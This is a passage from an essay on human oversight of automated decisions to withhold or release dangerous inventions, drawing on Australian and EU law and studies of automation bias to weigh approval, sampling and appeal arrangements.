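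The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him in 2018 by two judges to one. The majority accepted that the letter naturally read as settling the whole debt, but held that there had been no decision to cancel the interest because no official had reached a conclusion about it. Justice Kerr, dissenting, objected that this let the office disown a letter it had sent in its normal work. He also argued that the law must recognise decisions made without human mental processes, because agencies already relied on automated systems to make them. The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

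The majority's view harmed the person who had trusted the automated letter, though it may sound like a safeguard against government by machine. Similarly, an inventor who published after receiving an automated clearance might learn that the invention had never been legally cleared.

Australian legislators often avoid the problem by declaring that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* found 46 provisions in primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, advises that a system needs express legal authority to make a decision under legislation. It treats deciding whether something is in the public interest as a matter of judgement that needs special advice before anyone automates it. It also says that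 the law must nominate a person with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or a senior official. This guidance would apply more directly than Article 22 to a government decision to restrict an invention. But it does not ensure that the nominated person, who may never have seen the case, makes the decision.

Australia's rules on automated decisions are still changing. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has asked the Attorney-General to develop a general framework. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, a private member's bill introduced in September, would require human oversight of high-risk decisions. Barlow's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* describes a disability insurance bill that would let software exercise discretion and form the "states of mind"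 that the law requires.

### Being able to say no

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, overrule their answers and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. When a system identifies somebody from biometric data such as a face, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

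The EU AI Act lists hiring, education and policing among its high-risk uses, but not the screening of inventions, and it exempts systems used only for defence or national security. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to set a fixed timetable, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

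None of these laws would stop a journal from letting software reject a paper as too dangerous, or an AI company from letting software approve a release. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act requires an agency head to hold an opinion that disclosure would cause harm. A judge who reasoned like the majority in the Pintarich case might say that software cannot hold an opinion. But an official who glanced at the software's answer and agreed with it would presumably satisfy the Act. Whether requiring human approval keeps the decision in human hands therefore depends largely on what people do when they approve a machine's advice.

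### How often people catch wrong advice

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a 1999 experiment in which 40 people monitored gauges and did a tracking task with automated advice. All but one followed advice that was wrong, although they could have checked it and other information contradicted it.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified about 82% and 46% correctly.

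Training people about AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers critically. Half could consult ordinary advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The planted errors therefore lowered scores even among doctors who knew the risk, although the doctors did not simply copy them, since their scores would then probably have fallen much further.

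How much work a refusal takes also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they reported. An office that required a two-page memo to refuse a release but only one click to approve it would therefore encourage its reviewers to approve. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

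People can also adopt a system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without biased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. If software undervalued inventions from little-known institutions, a human approver might do so too.

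The researchers knew the right answers to all these tasks. Doctors also sometimes learn later that they were wrong, which teaches them when to distrust a machine. Reviewers of dangerous inventions rarely find out that they were wrong, so they may well do worse.

### Do people's overrides help?

A human approver might introduce more errors than they catch. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that human approval could start to reduce accuracy as the AI improves.

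Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked. A court system could identify these judges by checking what defendants did after release. An office that reviews inventions has no comparable record, so it would not know which reviewers to trust to overrule an algorithm.

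Studies of accuracy usually count wrongly releasing an invention and wrongly holding one back as equal mistakes, even though only a hold can be reversed. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 worrying inventions, 50 of which are too dangerous to publish, and wrongly recommends releasing five of those. A reviewer who catches wrong advice as often as the most experienced radiologists did would stop about two of the five. The same reviewer might also wrongly overrule 2% of the program's recommendations to release the 950 harmless inventions, delaying 19 of them.

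The reviewer has made 17 more mistakes than they have corrected, so the office's accuracy has fallen. Yet keeping two dangerous methods from people who would misuse them might be worth 19 temporary delays. If the reviewer could also release inventions that the program had marked to be held, the review could do more harm than good, because one careless release might cause more damage than the reviewer had prevented.

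### A false sense of security

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally cannot provide this oversight, and that the policies do harm by making it acceptable to adopt software that would otherwise seem too unreliable or controversial. Both the agency that uses the software and the company that sold it can answer criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision.

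The argument applies well to dangerous inventions. A legislature would probably refuse to let software that is known to miss toxins decide what may be published. It might agree if an official had to approve each release, but an official who trusted the software would miss the same toxins. The approval requirement would then have helped put a bad system into use.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its human overseers can do what it expects of them. The public should then be able to review this case and reject it. He does not conclude that agencies should remove people. An office could test its approvers by occasionally giving them a wrong recommendation on purpose, much as airports project images of weapons onto the X-rays of harmless bags. If the approvers stopped only one in five of the dangerous recommendations planted this way, the office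 could no longer call their approval a safeguard.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system, here the approver, can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. Cummings says the control room's instruments were misleading and too complex, and that they overwhelmed the people reading them.

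Cummings also describes a case in which the human operators had almost no real authority. During the Iraq war, operators of the American Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice of target. Their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The operators had a veto throughout, but it would be unfair to say that they freely chose those targets.

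A junior editor who must approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each, about as long as the American patent screeners spend on an application. If one of the papers led to an attack, investigators would find the editor's name on the approval, but they might not ask who had decided that one person could handle 200 cases. Australia's practice of nominating a minister or senior official is better in this respect, because that person can change the staffing or withdraw the system.

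### What oversight can still do

Human overseers sometimes notice when a machine is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused a program to show them some incorrect risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, so they did not depend on the score alone. Similarly, someone reviewing an invention would need to read the method itself, not just the software's summary of it.

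Overseers also do better when they expect to explain themselves. Cummings reports an experiment with simulated flights in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from trusting the automation and performed better overall. Wiener suspected that people use machines to escape responsibility, and the experiment is some evidence that people take more care when they are answerable. Cummings also warns that people put in less effort when a group shares a task, and recommends involving as few people as possible. An office that wanted two approvers could keep each from seeing the other's answer, so neither could rely on the other.

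*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* draws a stricter conclusion from people's tendency to grow complacent. With some exceptions, it argues, nobody should use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at the task. This reasoning is plausible, because complacent supervisors add little safety, so most of it must come from the tool. But an office that accepted this standard might wait a long time for evidence that a program met it for decisions about dangerous inventions.

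Even poor overseers have one advantage over a perfect copy of the software, because people can persuade them. An inventor can show a reviewer that a supposedly new danger has been in textbooks for years, and a worried colleague can ask for a delay. This helps only if the reviewer has the time to listen and the authority to act, which depends on how the office divides the work.

### People choose the values and the cut-off

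People can decide in advance how much each kind of mistake matters and have software apply their answer. Suppose a legislature publicly decides that releasing a dangerous invention is 2,000 times as bad as needlessly holding a harmless one for six months. The legislators have then made a real choice, and the program should follow it by holding any invention with more than about a one in 2,000 chance of being dangerous.

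German law offers some support for this approach. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that automation may be lawful in the borderline case where an authority has limited its own discretion through internal rules. Australian drafters at OPC are warier, and warn that parliamentary committees look out for systems that apply fixed criteria inflexibly to cases that officials should judge individually. Both views are reasonable, because a fixed cut-off prevents favouritism but also prevents sensible exceptions.

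A bigger difficulty is that the program would have to estimate very small probabilities correctly. If it gave each of 2,000 inventions a one in 2,000 chance of being dangerous, about one should prove dangerous. If the true risk were twice as high, about two would. Nobody could reliably tell the difference from so few cases. With 100,000 inventions, the expected numbers would be about 50 and 100, which experts could tell apart, but they would have to assess all 100,000. A precise cut-off could therefore give the public a false impression of control. Legislators would also have to revise the numbers as defences improved, or useful inventions would remain on hold because of a danger that had passed.

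### The machine may hold, but only a person may release

In a second arrangement, the software may withhold an invention on its own, but a named person who has read it must approve publication, because publication cannot be undone. This reverses the State Department's practice with old cables.

Requiring human approval adds little work to a journal's ordinary cases, because an editor already approves every paper. Suppose the journal receives 10,000 manuscripts a year and the software holds 200, of which ten are dangerous. A specialist who spends a day on each could review all 200 in a working year. If the 190 harmless papers wait three months on average, their authors lose a combined 47 years. Some of that delay might matter a great deal, for instance if one of the papers described a treatment. If the software held 1,000 papers instead, the same specialist would still have 800 left to review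 at the end of the year.

If a patent office required a named person to spend an hour on each of 600,000 applications before publication, it would need about 350 full-time reviewers. It could save money by letting one official approve thousands of low-scoring applications at once, but that official would be approving the software's cut-off without knowing anything about the individual inventions.

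Like the regulators discussed earlier, the named person has a reason to refuse too often, since a disaster brings more blame than a missing cure. The office could reduce this bias by requiring written reasons for every hold longer than, say, 60 days, and then passing the case to a second reviewer. It should not release the paper automatically after that deadline, because a paper could then be released just because a reviewer was too busy to assess it. Publishing how long harmless papers wait would also show the delays that excessive caution causes.

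### Reviewers who have not seen the machine's answer

Reviewers who know the software's recommendation tend to adopt it, so an office could have them judge some cases without it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, for example by having them decide before seeing its suggestion. Among the 199 participants, those who used these designs relied on wrong suggestions less than those who just received a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an office that let staff choose their own software might lose this protection.

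The choice of sample matters because dangerous inventions are rare. Suppose the journal's software clears 9,800 papers and ten of them are dangerous. If reviewers read a random 5%, or 490 papers, they have only a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten. They could instead sample from the papers that the software rated riskiest but still cleared. If the 980 riskiest included eight of the ten and reviewers read a random half of those 980, they would almost certainly see at least one.

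They would then never see the other two, which the software had rated harmless with high confidence. These mistakes are the most informative because they show which kinds of danger the software misses. A sensible sample would include papers from every part of the range. None of the sampled papers could be published until someone had read them, since finding a dangerous one afterwards would be too late. At an hour each, reading 490 papers would take about 12 working weeks, and nearly all the authors affected would have done nothing to warrant the delay.

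Disagreement between reviewers and software does not show which of them is right. The office could send disputed cases to a fresh panel, like the one suggested earlier for checking past decisions, but this would take more time.

### Letting people appeal

Several of the laws above give people a way to challenge an automated decision. Under Article 22, people affected by most permitted automated decisions can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. France's Constitutional Council went further by requiring officials who hear an administrative appeal to decide without relying solely on the algorithm. An inventor could use such an appeal to supply a fact the software missed, such as an earlier publication of the same method.

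An appeal is of little use to an inventor who does not know what objections to answer. The office would have to say roughly what it considered dangerous, and sometimes even that would give an attacker a clue. It could give its full reasons to an independent advocate with a security clearance, who would argue for the inventor without revealing those reasons. The inventor would then have to rely on an advocate who could not tell them everything, but that is better than having no one argue their case.

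Appeals are also another way for a dangerous invention to get out. If all ten of the journal's dangerous papers went to appeal each year, and the panel wrongly released one in twenty, a dangerous paper would get out about once every two years. Persistent or well-funded authors would have the best chance of winning release. Limiting each author to one appeal unless the facts change would reduce the risk, but it would also leave some harmless papers restricted by mistake.

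People who might suffer from a release have no similar right, since they do not know about the invention. An office could appoint someone to represent them in the appeal and request a second review before publication. That would make the hearings fairer, but it would further delay hearings for the 190 harmless papers.
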